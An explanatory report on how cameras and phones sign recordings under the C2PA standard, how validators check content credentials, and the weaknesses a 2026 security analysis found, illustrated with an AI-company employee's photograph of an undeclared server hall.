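# Cameras and phones that sign what they record: can a signature prove that an insider's recording is genuine?

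## What does it mean for a camera to sign a recording?

Some digital cameras and phones sign what they record. While saving a photograph or video, the device computes a short piece of data, called a digital signature, from the file and a secret number stored on the device. Anyone who receives the file can use the signature to check what kind of device made it and whether anyone has changed it since. Most of these devices follow the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that six technology and media companies founded in 2021.

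Suppose an employee of an AI developer hands over a photograph of a long room full of server racks. The employee says it shows a computing hall that the company has not declared to the authorities. The company replies that no such hall exists and that the picture was made by an image generator. The recipient cannot inspect the site and has to decide whether the photograph is real.

### Why looking at the picture is not enough

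People are now bad at telling real photographs from AI-made ones, even when they look closely. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 people without forensic training a mix of real evidence photographs (dented cars, broken screens, parcels on doorsteps) and AI-made counterparts. The participants judged 64.8% of the images correctly, but caught only 48.5% and 51.0% of the fakes from the two strongest generators, about what guessing would achieve. They also rejected 35.8% of the real photographs, which matters just as much to an employee who is telling the truth. Four general-purpose AI models never called a real photograph fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from the generator that was hardest to detect.

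A recipient at a regulator or a newspaper would probably do better than these participants, who could not zoom in. Training also seems to help. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026), 32 analysts working for the US government got better at telling real images from AI-generated ones after a 30-minute lesson. But they took part in 2024, and image generators have improved a lot since then.

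Software built to detect AI images does better than general-purpose models, but it has limits. In a Microsoft study, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) guess that proprietary detectors could reach roughly 95% accuracy on known generators when nobody has tried to fool them. They cite much lower figures for off-the-shelf tools. They also describe a trick that the company in this case could use. It would feed the employee's real photograph to an image generator, get back a near-copy, and publish a detector's correct finding that the near-copy is synthetic. Many people would then conclude that the original was fake too.

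Another approach is to have AI companies mark whatever their generators produce with a visible label or a hidden watermark. A forger can avoid this by using an openly available model that adds no mark. Labels can also mislead people. Lynch and Hanna (2025), writing for Google in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, cite research in which people who knew that some images carried an "AI" label wrongly assumed the unlabelled ones involved no AI.

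Signing at capture leaves the work of proof to people with real recordings, who want others to believe them, whereas labelling depends on forgers marking their own fakes, which they have strong reasons not to do.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, expects platforms to get worse at spotting AI content and thinks it will be "more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media". Engadget reported the remark in *Instagram chief* and objected that this makes camera makers responsible for a platform's problem.

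### A signature on four pixels

To show the arithmetic behind a signature, suppose the employee's photograph has only four pixels, with brightness values 52, 120, 200 and 33.

The camera first computes a *hash*, a short number of fixed length that depends on every part of the file. A toy hash function might start with the first pixel, multiply by 31, add the next pixel, keep only the last three digits, and repeat until the pixels run out. For pixels 52, 120, 200 and 33, the running total goes 52, 732, 892, 685, so the hash is 685. If somebody brightens the first pixel from 52 to 53, a change too small to see, the running total goes 53, 763, 853, 476, so the hash changes completely, to 476.

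A hash alone would not stop a forger, who could alter the picture and compute a new hash to match. So the camera transforms the hash in a way that others can check but cannot imitate. It does this with a *key pair*, two matching numbers that the device generates together. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. In this example the private key is 675 and the public key is 3, and both are used with a third number, 1081, which is also public.

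To sign a picture, the camera raises the picture's hash to the power of 675, divides by 1081 and keeps the remainder. For a hash of 685, the remainder is 50, which is the *digital signature*. To check the signature, the recipient raises 50 to the power of 3, which gives 125,000, divides by 1081 and again keeps the remainder. The result is 685, which matches the picture's hash.

| | Original picture | One pixel changed |
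|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 52, 120, 200, 33 | 53, 120, 200, 33 |
| Hash that the recipient computes | 685 | 476 |
| Signature that came with the file | 50 | 50 |
| Hash that the recipient recovers from the signature | 685 | 685 |
| Result | Match | No match |

The altered picture would need the signature 400, and working that out takes the private key.

With numbers this small, both the hash and the key are easy to break. The pixels 53, 120, 200 and 242 also hash to 685, so a forger could change two pixels to get these values and keep the old signature. Anyone who notices that 1081 is 23 times 47 can calculate the private key. Real systems use much larger keys, sometimes with different arithmetic, and hash functions such as SHA-256, whose output is 256 binary digits long. According to the *C2PA and Content Credentials Explainer*, the chance of finding another file with the same hash is so low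 that it is practically impossible.

The mismatch shows that something changed, but not what. Brightening one pixel breaks the signature, and so does pasting in forty racks. An honest crop breaks it too, which is a practical problem because newspapers routinely crop and adjust photographs, as Starling Lab points out in *Authenticated Camera Capture*. A camera can also sign more than pixels. Under the C2PA standard, it signs a manifest, which is a bundle of statements about the file that includes the hash.

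### From a key to a camera

So far the recipient knows that whoever held a certain private key signed this exact file, but not who that was. A dishonest employee could generate a key pair on a laptop, sign an AI-made picture of a server hall and claim that the key belongs to a camera.

A *certificate* is a statement, signed by an authority, that a given public key belongs to a given kind of device or program. Checking the authority's signature requires the authority's own public key, which a higher authority can vouch for with a second certificate. The recipient's software follows this chain until it reaches an authority on its list of trusted ones. If it never reaches one, even a mathematically valid signature gives the recipient no evidence that the recording came from a camera. Secure websites rely on the same technology, as C2PA (2025) notes in *C2PA Content Credentials Explained*, but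 C2PA keeps its own trust list. An authority can also revoke a certificate, for instance after someone steals the private key.

To make the private key harder to steal, the better devices keep it in a *secure chip*, a separate processor hardened against attack. The chip creates the key, signs what the rest of the device sends it, and never releases the key. An attacker who takes over the camera's ordinary software therefore cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere.

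The attacker may still be able to use the key without extracting it. A chip that signs whatever hash it receives will sign the hash of an AI-made picture just as it would any other. Young and colleagues find that most platforms can prevent the export of a key but offer very limited protection against its use by the wrong program. The recipient therefore has reason to check what software was running on the device. *Attestation* provides evidence about this in the form of a report, signed by the device's hardware, on what the device is and what software it started with. A certificate authority can require such a report before it certifies the device's key. On some phones the report shows whether the phone is a genuine physical one, how recent its security updates are and which app is requesting the certificate. It is much harder to get this assurance about an ordinary laptop, because its owner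 can usually replace or modify any program on it.

A camera's owner can set its clock to any date, so a date from that clock proves little. To get a *trusted timestamp*, the device sends the hash to an outside time service, which adds the time from its own clock and signs the two together. This shows that the data existed at that time, though it could be older.

Suppose the company now admits that the hall existed but claims to have emptied it in March. A July timestamp shows only that the photograph existed by July, so the employee could have taken it in February. To rule that out, the signed data must include something that did not exist before a known time. *Apple Reference Image* (Apple, 2026) describes a phone that regularly collects fresh tokens from a time service, signs the latest one along with the picture, and requests another afterwards. The photograph must then date from between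 the two tokens.

Timestamps have a second use. Certificates expire, and a timestamp from before the expiry date lets later recipients go on relying on the signature.

### Provenance and genuineness

If every check succeeds, the recipient has learned that a device of a known kind signed the employee's file, that nobody has altered the signed data since, and that the file existed by a certain date. These facts are part of the file's *provenance*, the recorded history of what made it, when, and what anyone did to it afterwards.

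The recipient had a different question, which was whether this is a *genuine recording*, meaning a recording of a real scene that is what the employee says it is. C2PA's explainer acknowledges that provenance information alone cannot settle whether content is true. A certified camera with unmodified software can photograph a real server hall that belongs to another company, a hall that the developer declared years ago, or a high-quality screen displaying a fake. No camera can record that a hall is undeclared, because that depends on what the developer has told the authorities. To establish it, the recipient has to identify the place and compare it with the developer's declarations.

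Signing still narrows the dispute. If the signature is valid, the company can no longer simply say that someone made the picture with an image generator. It has to argue that the device was faulty, that somebody staged the scene, or that the employee misdescribed a real room. The recipient can investigate claims like these, for example by asking which building has the ceiling shown in the recording.

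An unsigned photograph can be genuine. Most cameras in use do not sign, and the employee may have had only an old phone. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to whether people should distrust media without credentials, and adds that the standard should not lead people to trust all unsigned media less than signed media.

### Where the idea came from

Signing at capture is older than the current image generators. It came in part from human rights work, where governments and others dismissed real footage as false. Around 2011 WITNESS, which helps people use video to document abuses, began building phone apps with the Guardian Project, a group of privacy-minded software developers. WITNESS announced their first release, a visual privacy tool, in *ObscuraCam v1* (2011). InformaCam followed. *Introducing InformaCam* (harlo, 2012) explained that the app recorded the phone's position, compass bearing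 and nearby cell towers along with each picture, and signed the data with the user's private key, so that the pictures could serve as evidence in court. The signature identified a person, whereas today's devices mostly sign as a camera model or an app.

Few people have a special app installed when something happens in front of them. Writing for WITNESS, Gregory (2014) added in *How An Eyewitness Mode Helps Activists (and Others) Be Trusted* that such an app could mark its user out as an activist in a dangerous place. Gregory wanted ordinary cameras and phones to offer an optional "eyewitness" or "proof" mode. WITNESS and its partners took the idea to the big technology companies, including Apple in about 2016 or 2017, but Gregory (2026) writes in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that "we were too early". Meanwhile, a few camera makers sold their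 own signing systems, which researchers broke.

Interest in signed recordings grew as fakes got easier to make. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic set up C2PA in February 2021. It merged the technical work of two earlier projects, one led by Adobe and the other by Microsoft and the BBC (C2PA, 2021). In October 2023 Leica presented the M11-P as the first camera with C2PA's credentials (Leica, 2023), and Nikon and Canon have since brought out cameras that support the standard. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, were the first phones to attach credentials to every photograph from their built-in camera app. In September 2026 Apple gave the iPhone 18 Pro a signing mode of its own design, which the photographer has to switch on.

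## How does a content credential work, and how well is it checked?

Suppose the employee photographed the server hall with a camera that follows the C2PA standard. As the camera saves the picture, it attaches the signed manifest, also called a *content credential*. In a JPEG, the manifest is stored inside the file, ahead of the picture data. In January 2026, C2PA (2026) published version 2.3 of the technical specification, which sets out what a manifest contains and how software should check it.

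### What the camera signs

The camera first writes a set of *assertions*, which are labelled statements about the picture. It then lists them in a *claim* and signs the claim. The manifest for the employee's photograph might have these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Metadata assertion | Camera maker and model, time on the camera's clock, perhaps the location |
| Thumbnail assertion | A small copy of the picture |
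| Actions assertion | "Created", with a code for how the picture came about |
| Hard binding assertion | A hash of the file, and a list of any bytes that the hash leaves out |
| Claim | The name of the signing product, and a hash of each assertion |
| Claim signature | The camera's signature on the claim, with its certificates |
| Timestamp (optional) | A time service's signature on the claim signature |

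The camera signs only the claim, but the signature also protects the assertions and the picture through a chain of hashes. If somebody changes a pixel, the file no longer matches the hash in the hard binding assertion. If they update that hash, the assertion no longer matches its own hash in the claim. If they update the claim as well, the signature no longer verifies.

The claim contains two lists of assertions. The signer vouches for the "created" assertions, while the "gathered" ones come from elsewhere, such as a person who types in a caption. If the employee adds the caption "undeclared hall, building 4", the signature will show that nobody has changed the caption since, but the specification does not attribute it to the signer.

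The first action in an ordinary manifest must be either "created" or "opened". It comes with a code, the *digital source type*, that distinguishes a camera capture from, for example, the output of an AI model. The camera's software sets this code, so the code is only as reliable as the software.

### The bytes that the hash leaves out

An ordinary manifest must contain exactly one *hard binding*, the hash that ties the manifest to the file. For a long video, this can be a tree of hashes, so software can check each piece before playing it and detect whether pieces are missing or out of order.

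The hash cannot cover the entire file, because it is stored in the manifest, which is inside the file, and so it would have to include itself. The camera instead reserves a gap for the manifest, hashes everything else, and then fills the gap. The bytes it does not hash form an *exclusion range*. C2PA warns that an attacker may be able to replace unused padding in this range with data that affects how other programs read the file, and it requires signing products to prevent this.

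Since version 2.2, from May 2025, the specification has let a camera exclude from the hash not only the manifest but also the file's traditional metadata, which can include the GPS location. Suppose the four-pixel photograph from the previous section, whose hash was 685, has a fifth number, 17, that stands for the location. If the camera includes the location in the hash, the toy hash becomes 252, and changing the location to 18 turns it into 253. If the camera excludes the location, the hash stays at 685 whatever the location is, so anybody can change the recorded location to another city without breaking the signature.

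The specification recommends that the hash cover the metadata where possible. Under the specification, the signer vouches for the location if the camera copies it into a created assertion, but is not responsible for its accuracy if it appears only in the file's traditional metadata, even if the hash covers it. This distinction matters in the employee's case because the dispute may depend on which site the photograph shows.

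### Edits and timestamps

Suppose a newspaper crops the photograph. The crop breaks the original hard binding, so an editing program that supports C2PA writes a second manifest with a new hash and its own signature. It keeps the camera's manifest in the file and refers to the original photograph as an *ingredient*. It also records what it did ("opened", then "cropped") and whether the original passed its checks. An editor may remove some assertions from the older manifest, such as the location, but must record the removal. Nobody may remove the list of actions or the hard binding.

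A later recipient can still check the camera's signature on the old manifest, but the original picture is no longer in the file, so the recipient cannot check the old hash against it and has to rely on the editing program for that step. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that checking a signature also cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. For example, if somebody retouches the photograph in a program that strips out the manifest and then opens it in one that supports C2PA, the recorded history starts with the retouched version. The employee's original file is therefore much better evidence than a published copy.

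To get a trusted timestamp, the camera sends its finished signature to a time service, so the timestamp cannot be part of the data that the camera signed. C2PA encourages timestamps but does not require them.

### What happens when the recipient checks the photograph

An official at a regulator now opens the employee's file in a *validator*, which is software that checks content credentials. The order can vary, but the work goes roughly like this:

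1. The validator finds the manifest. If there are several, it starts with the most recent one.
2. It checks the timestamp, if there is one. The timestamp must match the signature and come from a time service that the validator accepts. If it fails, the validator ignores it and uses today's date instead.
3. It follows the camera's certificate up to an authority on its trust list, and checks that the certificate was in force at the time from the timestamp.
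4. It uses the camera's public key to check the signature on the claim.
5. It looks for evidence that the authority has revoked the certificate. The camera may have stored a reply from the authority when it signed. If not, the validator may ask the authority online, or may skip the question.
6. It computes the hash of each assertion again and compares it with the claim. It also checks the manifests of any ingredients.
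7. It computes the hash of the file, apart from the exclusion ranges, and compares it with the hard binding.

The specification defines three grades for a manifest. A *Well-Formed* manifest follows the rules of the format. A *Valid* one also has an intact signature and a certificate that was in force and is not ruled out by any known revocation. A *Trusted* one is Valid and comes from a signer whose certificate leads to the trust list. The validator returns the grade and a list of codes, some for failures and others only for information.

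| Result | What it means for the employee's photograph |
|---|---|
| No manifest | The camera never signed the file, or the manifest got lost. The origin is unknown. |
| File does not match the hard binding | Somebody changed the file, or the validator found the wrong manifest. The code does not distinguish the two. |
| Signature does not match | Somebody changed the claim, or the signature belongs to something else. |
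| Signer not trusted | Somebody signed the file, but no authority on the list vouches for the signer. |
| Certificate revoked | The authority withdrew the certificate, and the validator could not establish that the signature came first. |
| Outside the certificate's dates | The signature falls outside the certificate's dates, or there is no usable timestamp and the certificate has expired since. |
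| Revocation check skipped (information only) | The validator did not ask the authority. The photograph can still come out as Trusted. |
| Extra exclusions present (information only) | The hash leaves out more than the manifest. The location may be among the unprotected data. |
| Trusted, and the file matches | A signer with an accepted certificate signed this file, and nobody has changed the protected parts since. |

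The official should read the codes as well as the grade, because a photograph can be graded Trusted even if the validator skipped the revocation check and the location is unprotected. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* similarly argues that provenance works better when people can inspect and challenge it than when a program shows only a badge.

### Who decides which signatures count

In 2023 somebody made a certificate at home, put Leica's name on it and used it to sign a fake. Adobe's public checking page, Verify, displayed the fake as though it came from a Leica camera. The signature was mathematically valid. Comparing its public key with Leica's real key would have revealed the forgery, but Verify apparently checked only the name.

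At the time, whoever set up a validator decided which authorities it accepted. In January 2024, version 2.0 of the specification introduced a default trust list that C2PA manages. C2PA's threat model now includes self-signed certificates that imitate real ones, as an attack on validators that mishandle the trust list. A validator that uses the list properly would find no accepted authority behind the home-made Leica certificate and would report the signer as untrusted.

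The specification is unclear about how to treat a manifest from an unknown signer. Its definitions allow the manifest to be graded Valid and attributed to whatever product name appears in the claim, which a forger can type in. Its step-by-step procedure, however, calls for rejecting such a claim. A validator built to follow the definitions could therefore show the name "Leica" on a forgery, so an official should insist on the Trusted grade.

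The list contains certificate authorities, so it covers camera makers only indirectly. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes content credentials, says in *C2PA conformance program* that an authority must meet C2PA's certificate policy before it can join the list and issue certificates to approved products. To get a product approved, the maker signs a legal agreement with C2PA, submits evidence such as diagrams and documentation, and answers questions from the programme's staff. The programme covers validators as well as cameras and editing software.

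The programme has two *assurance levels* for products that sign. Level 2 means more confidence than level 1 that what the product signs reflects how it is supposed to behave. The maker has to explain how the product creates and stores its keys and how it resists misconfiguration, abuse and attack. C2PA then sets the highest level the product can reach, based on the security of its whole design. One C2PA document gives the security requirements for each level, and the certificate policy gives the requirements for the certificates. An individual phone can receive a certificate at a lower level than its model's maximum. The certificate states the level, so the official can check it for the camera that signed the employee's photograph.

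A regulator can depart from C2PA's choices, because the specification lets users add authorities or keep a private list of individual signers they trust. The threat model also describes special-purpose validators that accept only a few known sources, which reduces the risk of confusing one signer with another.

### An independent security analysis

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough outside test of the standard so far. Nine of its eleven authors work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). The other two are Neal Krawetz of the forensics company Hacker Factor, who has been examining C2PA since 2021, and Edward Zieglar of the US National Security Agency. The team published the analysis in April 2026 and revised it in June.

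The full study covers version 2.2 of the specification and version 0.1 of the conformance programme. A shorter summary extends the conclusions to versions 2.3 and 2.4. The team examined the specification, ran sample files through several public validators, tested Google's Pixel 10 phone and built a formal model of the standard's core protocols. Such a model specifies exactly what each party sends and accepts, and assumes an attacker who can intercept and alter messages but cannot break the cryptography. Software then searches for every kind of exchange these rules permit. If the camera and the validator can finish with different values for the same item, the protocol does not guarantee agreement on it.

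Golaszewski and colleagues find only two security goals in the specification:

- *Claim integrity*: validators can detect tampering with the credential.
- *Weak file integrity*: validators can detect changes to the file outside the exclusion range.

They argue that any such system also needs three more:

- *Timestamp agreement*: the camera and the validator agree on the timestamp.
- *Validator consistency*: validators with the same version and trust lists reach the same verdict.
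- *Strong file integrity*: validators can detect a change to any part of the file.

They conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five and that people should not yet rely on it for journalism, legal evidence or other high-stakes uses.

Much of this verdict rests on stolen or misused keys. Anyone who can sign with a compromised key can produce a valid-looking credential for a fake, and a validator that doesn't check whether the key has been revoked will accept it. That defeats all five goals. Against an attacker without such a key, the core of the system looks much stronger. In the formal model, cameras and validators do agree on the assertions. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's February announcement of a talk on the same research, stated that C2PA "achieves its limited goal" of making tampering with assertions evident. None of the four illustrated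 examples in the April summary changes the pixels of a signed photograph while keeping its original signature.

### Revoked certificates that still work

In the clearest example of the revocation problem, the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-made image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues checked the image with two validators that C2PA lists as conforming. Adobe Inspect reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

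C2PA made the online check optional to protect privacy. When a validator queries an authority about one certificate, an observer may work out which file somebody is checking. This could matter to an employee who does not want anyone to know that a regulator has the photograph. Golaszewski and colleagues propose that validators instead download the authority's complete list of revoked certificates, which would not reveal which certificate is being checked. But the specification forbids signing products from using such lists, on the grounds that they can be large and slow to download.

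Even a mandatory check would miss some fakes. Under the specification, a signature remains valid after the certificate is revoked if a trusted timestamp shows that it came before the revocation. This protects honest photographs taken while the certificate was good. But if a thief steals a key in May and the authority dates the revocation to August, fakes with timestamps from June will still pass. The official therefore needs to know when the key first became unsafe, which may be well before the recorded revocation date.

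### Timestamps that anyone can replace

In the formal model, a camera and a validator can also end up with different timestamps for the same photograph. The timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so someone can replace it. Golaszewski and colleagues did this with a sample image, and the validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

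Suppose the employee's photograph has a timestamp from July, and the employee left the company in August. Somebody at the company gets a copy, sends the same signature to an accepted time service in September and replaces the July timestamp with the new one. The copy now seems to show that the employee signed the picture after leaving. If the company waits until the camera's certificate has expired, the new timestamp will make the copy fail the check.

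The swap can make a photograph look newer but not older, because an honest time service stamps the current time. An attacker who controls an accepted time service could also make it look older. The July timestamp on the employee's own copy still proves that the signed photograph existed in July, which is a good reason to keep that copy safe. To prevent swaps, Golaszewski and colleagues suggest putting timestamped statements inside the signed data, much as Apple does with its time tokens.

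### A false location on a Pixel photograph

Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts the GPS location in an exclusion range. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a signed photograph from one of these phones. Proofmode Verify, a conforming validator, did not detect the change and displayed the false location.

This may be the most damaging finding for the employee, because a photograph from a declared site could appear to come from an undeclared one, or the other way round, and still carry a valid signature. The company could cast doubt on a genuine photograph just by pointing out that anyone might have altered the file. The official can spot the problem by looking for the "extra exclusions" code and checking whether the location appears in a created assertion. If it does not, the location needs other support, such as recognisable features of the building.

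The location is left unprotected so that people can delete it before they share a picture. Golaszewski and colleagues would allow this through additional signatures, so that a validator could tell a permitted deletion from a forged location.

### Credentials that expire and validators that disagree

The Arizona Secretary of State's office piloted C2PA. One of its images passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Such failures have been attributed partly to expired certificates. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, and a dispute over an AI facility could easily last longer than that.

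A trusted timestamp from before the expiry date is supposed to prevent this. According to a later passage in the specification, a manifest without a timestamp stops being valid when the certificate expires, although the introduction describes a camera's manifest as valid "indefinitely". If the employee's camera was offline and obtained no timestamp, the official should have one added while the camera's certificate is still in force. Since version 2.2, a program can do this in a separate manifest.

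Validators also disagree about files where revocation is not an issue. The paper reports that one tool could mark an image valid while another marked it invalid, and that tools could differ on whether AI had made it. It attributes this to missing information, such as the version of the specification behind a credential, and to rules that leave too much to the validator. A validator has to support only one version of the specification and may ignore parts of a manifest that it does not recognise. If the official's tool accepts the employee's photograph, the company may well find another that rejects it. The official would then have to compare the codes from both tools to find the reason.

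Certification does not settle such disagreements. Golaszewski and colleagues report that the conformance programme approves products without a technical review, relying largely on what companies say about their own products. It does not examine the source code and sets no security requirements for validators. The specification does not settle the disagreements either, because it sets requirements for file formats, signing tools and validators but does not define how companies implement them (C2PA, 2025). A place on the list of conforming products is therefore weak evidence that a validator works correctly. It is somewhat better evidence for a camera, because the maker has to describe the camera's security in detail.

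### What has changed since

Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro both adopted some of their suggestions, but their summary does not list which ones. One may well be recording version information. The UMBC Cyber Defense Lab had complained that credentials lacked it, and version 2.3 lets a camera record which version of the specification it used. Another may well be signing more of the metadata, since the lab had objected that the first software for the Pixel 10 left important metadata out of the signed claim. Even if Google has since added some of it, the altered GPS example shows that at least the location remained unprotected.

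The version number is a modest improvement, because cameras do not have to include it and validators may ignore it. It is still optional in C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification*, which is part of version 2.4. The revocation problem also remains in version 2.3, where a validator can skip the online check and still grade a photograph as Trusted.

C2PA does not seem to have published a detailed reply to the analysis. Version 2.4 came out in April 2026, the same month as the study, and the study's authors say it addresses none of their concerns.

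## Which cameras and phones sign at capture, and how?

In the employee's camera, an image sensor measures the light and produces one raw number per pixel. An internal link carries these numbers to a processor, which turns them into a viewable picture. Most sensors record only one colour at each pixel, so the processor estimates the missing colours from neighbouring pixels, a step called *demosaicing*. It then adjusts the brightness and compresses the result, usually into a JPEG.

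A signature protects the picture only from the point where the device signs it. Suppose the sensor measures the four pixels from earlier, 52, 120, 200 and 33, but tampered hardware on the internal link changes the first one to 53. A camera that signs the finished file signs the altered pixels' hash, 476, and the recipient finds nothing wrong. If the sensor had signed the original pixels' hash, 685, the recipient would detect the change.

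The earlier a device signs, the fewer of its parts the recipient has to trust. But as Apple points out, raw sensor values are not a usable picture. If the sensor signs them, something has to process them afterward, and the recipient has to trust that step.

### Camera bodies that sign the finished file

Leica, Sony, Canon and Nikon have released cameras that sign the finished file. The camera holds a private key and a certificate. After it processes the picture, its built-in software, called *firmware*, writes the manifest and signs it. The picture passes through the sensor, the internal link, the processor and the firmware before it is signed, so if any of them delivers a false picture, the camera signs it anyway.

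Sony's cameras can also sign raw files, which store the sensor's values before demosaicing. The values travel over the link from the sensor before the camera saves and signs them, so this differs from signing in the sensor.

The makers differ in whom they allow to sign. Leica builds signing into several of its cameras, according to Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. The other three have required users to get a licence, pay for activation or apply for a certificate.

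Sony offered signing only to news organisations from 2023 until 2 December 2026, when it opened the service to individual photographers. A photographer registers, buys a licence for $24.99 a year and installs it on one of ten compatible cameras. The camera then signs every photograph automatically. According to the web page for Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the licence covers still images in JPEG or Sony's raw format, but not video.

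Sony's video signing remains limited to news organisations. Sony makes a separate camcorder for them, the PXW-Z300, and in March 2026 it added video to Camera Verify, its online checking service. An employee filming a walk through the server hall therefore cannot sign the video with Sony's individual licence, even though most of the ten cameras shoot video well.

Individuals can upload a photograph to Camera Verify and get a web report, which they can share as a link. The report shows that a compatible Sony camera took the picture, what edits followed, who issued the report, and the date and time of capture. It can also show whether the subject was three-dimensional, though Stout notes that the system cannot always determine this. The photographer can hide some of these items but not all. The free plan includes one report credit a month, and paid plans include 30 or 100.

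Canon (2026) introduced its system in May 2026, at first in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It works with two professional cameras, the EOS R1 and the EOS R5 Mark II, requires paid activation and serves news organisations. An AI company's employee would not qualify, but a journalist who qualifies might lend them a camera. Canon's service issues the certificates and applies timestamps from outside time services. The capture time in the manifest, however, comes from the camera's own clock, and Canon warns that it may not match the actual time.

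Nikon (2025) added signing to the Z6III in August 2025 and aimed the service at media organisations and creators. Users registered with its online service, applied for a certificate and loaded it onto the camera. Signing restricted some kinds of shooting, and the camera added no provenance information to pictures edited inside it. Nikon suspended the service later that year, after the security flaw that led it to revoke certificates, and had not restored it by the start of December 2026. Fujifilm and Panasonic support the C2PA standard but have not yet released anything that signs.

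An official who receives the picture can learn little from the certificate about how the camera handled it before signing. Young and colleagues distinguish cheap point-and-shoot cameras from high-end models that may have secure chips. A secure chip protects the key, but the official would also want to know whether the camera was running the maker's firmware. The Canon and Nikon announcements do not mention any way for a camera to prove this to an outsider.

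### The Pixel 10 and attested software

Google's Pixel 10 phones also sign the finished file, but Google checks the phone's software before it certifies the signing key. Lynch and Hanna describe how this works:

1. The phone starts up in stages. Each stage measures the next one before handing over control, which leaves evidence of what software started.
2. The camera app asks for a new key pair. The Titan M2, a secure chip, creates the pair and keeps the private key.
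3. The phone produces an attestation. It states that the key was created inside the chip, that the phone is a genuine physical device running a certified version of Android, how recent its security updates are, and which app asked for the key.
4. Google's certificate authority checks the attestation and issues a certificate for the public key. It does not ask for the user's name or account.
5. When the user takes a photograph, the app writes the manifest and the chip signs it.

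The first step uses the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE). Each stage combines a secret value with a measurement of the next stage's code, and passes the result on. In the toy hash from earlier, suppose the phone's built-in secret is 407, the measurement of the program that starts the operating system is 52, and the measurement of the operating system is 120. Multiplying 407 by 31, adding 52 and keeping the last three digits gives 669. Doing the same with 669 and 120 gives 859. If the starting program is altered and its measurement becomes 53, the two results become 670 and 890. The phone derives keys from these values, so altered software gets different keys and cannot pass as the original. An attacker who replaces the starting program also can't work out the right value, because the built-in secret never leaves the earliest stage.

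A camera's owner has no comparable way to show an outsider what software the camera is running. On the Pixel, a dishonest employee who installed a modified Android or wrote a fake camera app should fail the check and get no certificate. The Pixel's security chip also makes keys hard to steal. It is certified at the highest level of resistance to attack in Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products.

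One part of the path that remains exposed runs from the sensor to the camera app. The attestation covers the phone's software and the key, but Google does not describe any check that the pixels came from the phone's own sensor. Google says it is working with C2PA on future assurance levels that would extend deeper into the hardware.

The other weakness is that Google checks the phone when it issues the certificate, not when someone takes the photograph. If malicious software takes over the running phone after the check, it may be able to get the chip to sign a false picture. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and that both need the latest security updates. An official should therefore be more cautious about a photograph from a phone with old software.

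The Pixel can date a photograph without a connection. It keeps a second clock in a protected part of its main processor, separate from the clock that the user can set, and synchronises it whenever the phone is online. If the phone loses its connection, this clock keeps running, and the phone uses it to sign its own timestamp the moment the user presses the shutter.

This only works while the phone stays on. If the employee turns it off before entering the building and back on inside, with no signal, the protected clock is no longer reliable. The timestamp also comes from the same device as the photograph, so it is only as reliable as the Pixel's hardware protection. An outside time service would still give the right time if somebody broke into the phone.

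A phone could also run out of certificates. For privacy reasons, each certificate is used for only one photograph, and the phone needs a connection to get more. A phone that is offline for a day presumably has to fetch a supply in advance, but Google's description does not give the size of that supply.

The Pixel's camera app signs every JPEG photograph by default, which is a large practical advantage. An employee who comes across the hall unexpectedly does not need to have bought a licence or chosen a special mode. In September 2025 the app signed only JPEGs. Google says its Photos app can also display credentials for videos, but that does not show that the Pixel signs the videos it records.

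Other Android apps can use the same attestation and secure storage, so an organisation that receives evidence from insiders could build its own signing app if it could persuade a certificate authority to approve the app.

### What Samsung signs

Samsung's Galaxy S25 added C2PA credentials to photographs that the user edited with AI. PetaPixel's *Samsung’s Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It’s AI’s Fault* (2025) reported that the phone added none to pictures made without AI, and objected that certifying real photographs had been the original point of the system. Android Authority called Samsung one of the first phone makers to adopt C2PA, but this does not mean that the S25 signs every photograph it takes.

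Samsung later extended the feature to older phones, but PhoneArena describes it as a log of AI changes made in the Gallery app, so a photograph still gets a credential only after an AI edit. The employee's untouched photograph from a Galaxy S25 would have no credential. Editing it with an AI tool would add one, but the credential would record the AI edit, which the employee would not want the official to see. It is unclear whether newer models such as the Galaxy S26 sign ordinary photographs.

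### The iPhone 18 Pro and signing in the sensor

Apple Reference Image moves the signature to the start of the path. The phone makes a signed *digital negative* from the raw sensor data, and Apple's servers can later "develop" it into a viewable *reference image*.

According to Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, each sensor generates its own key pair when it first starts up on the production line. The sensor never releases the private key, and Apple certifies the public one. The phone's secure chip, the Secure Enclave, also has a key. Apple records which sensor and which Secure Enclave belong to the same phone, so that a genuine sensor moved into another device will fail the check.

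The employee switches the feature on in the settings and selects Reference mode in the camera app. The sensor then restarts in a state in which its firmware cannot modify the data, and signs the pixel values immediately after capturing them, before the operating system receives them. If somebody injects false pixels into the internal link, or takes over the operating system and retouches the picture, the values no longer match the sensor's signature.

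A few facts about the picture come from outside the sensor, such as the focal length and the limits of any digital zoom. The Secure Enclave signs these facts, which Apple says cannot change the pixel values.

### How Apple dates a photograph

Apple dates a photograph with the two time tokens described earlier, one the phone collects beforehand and one it requests afterwards. Phones worldwide replace the first token every 15 minutes on average, though the interval depends on the network.

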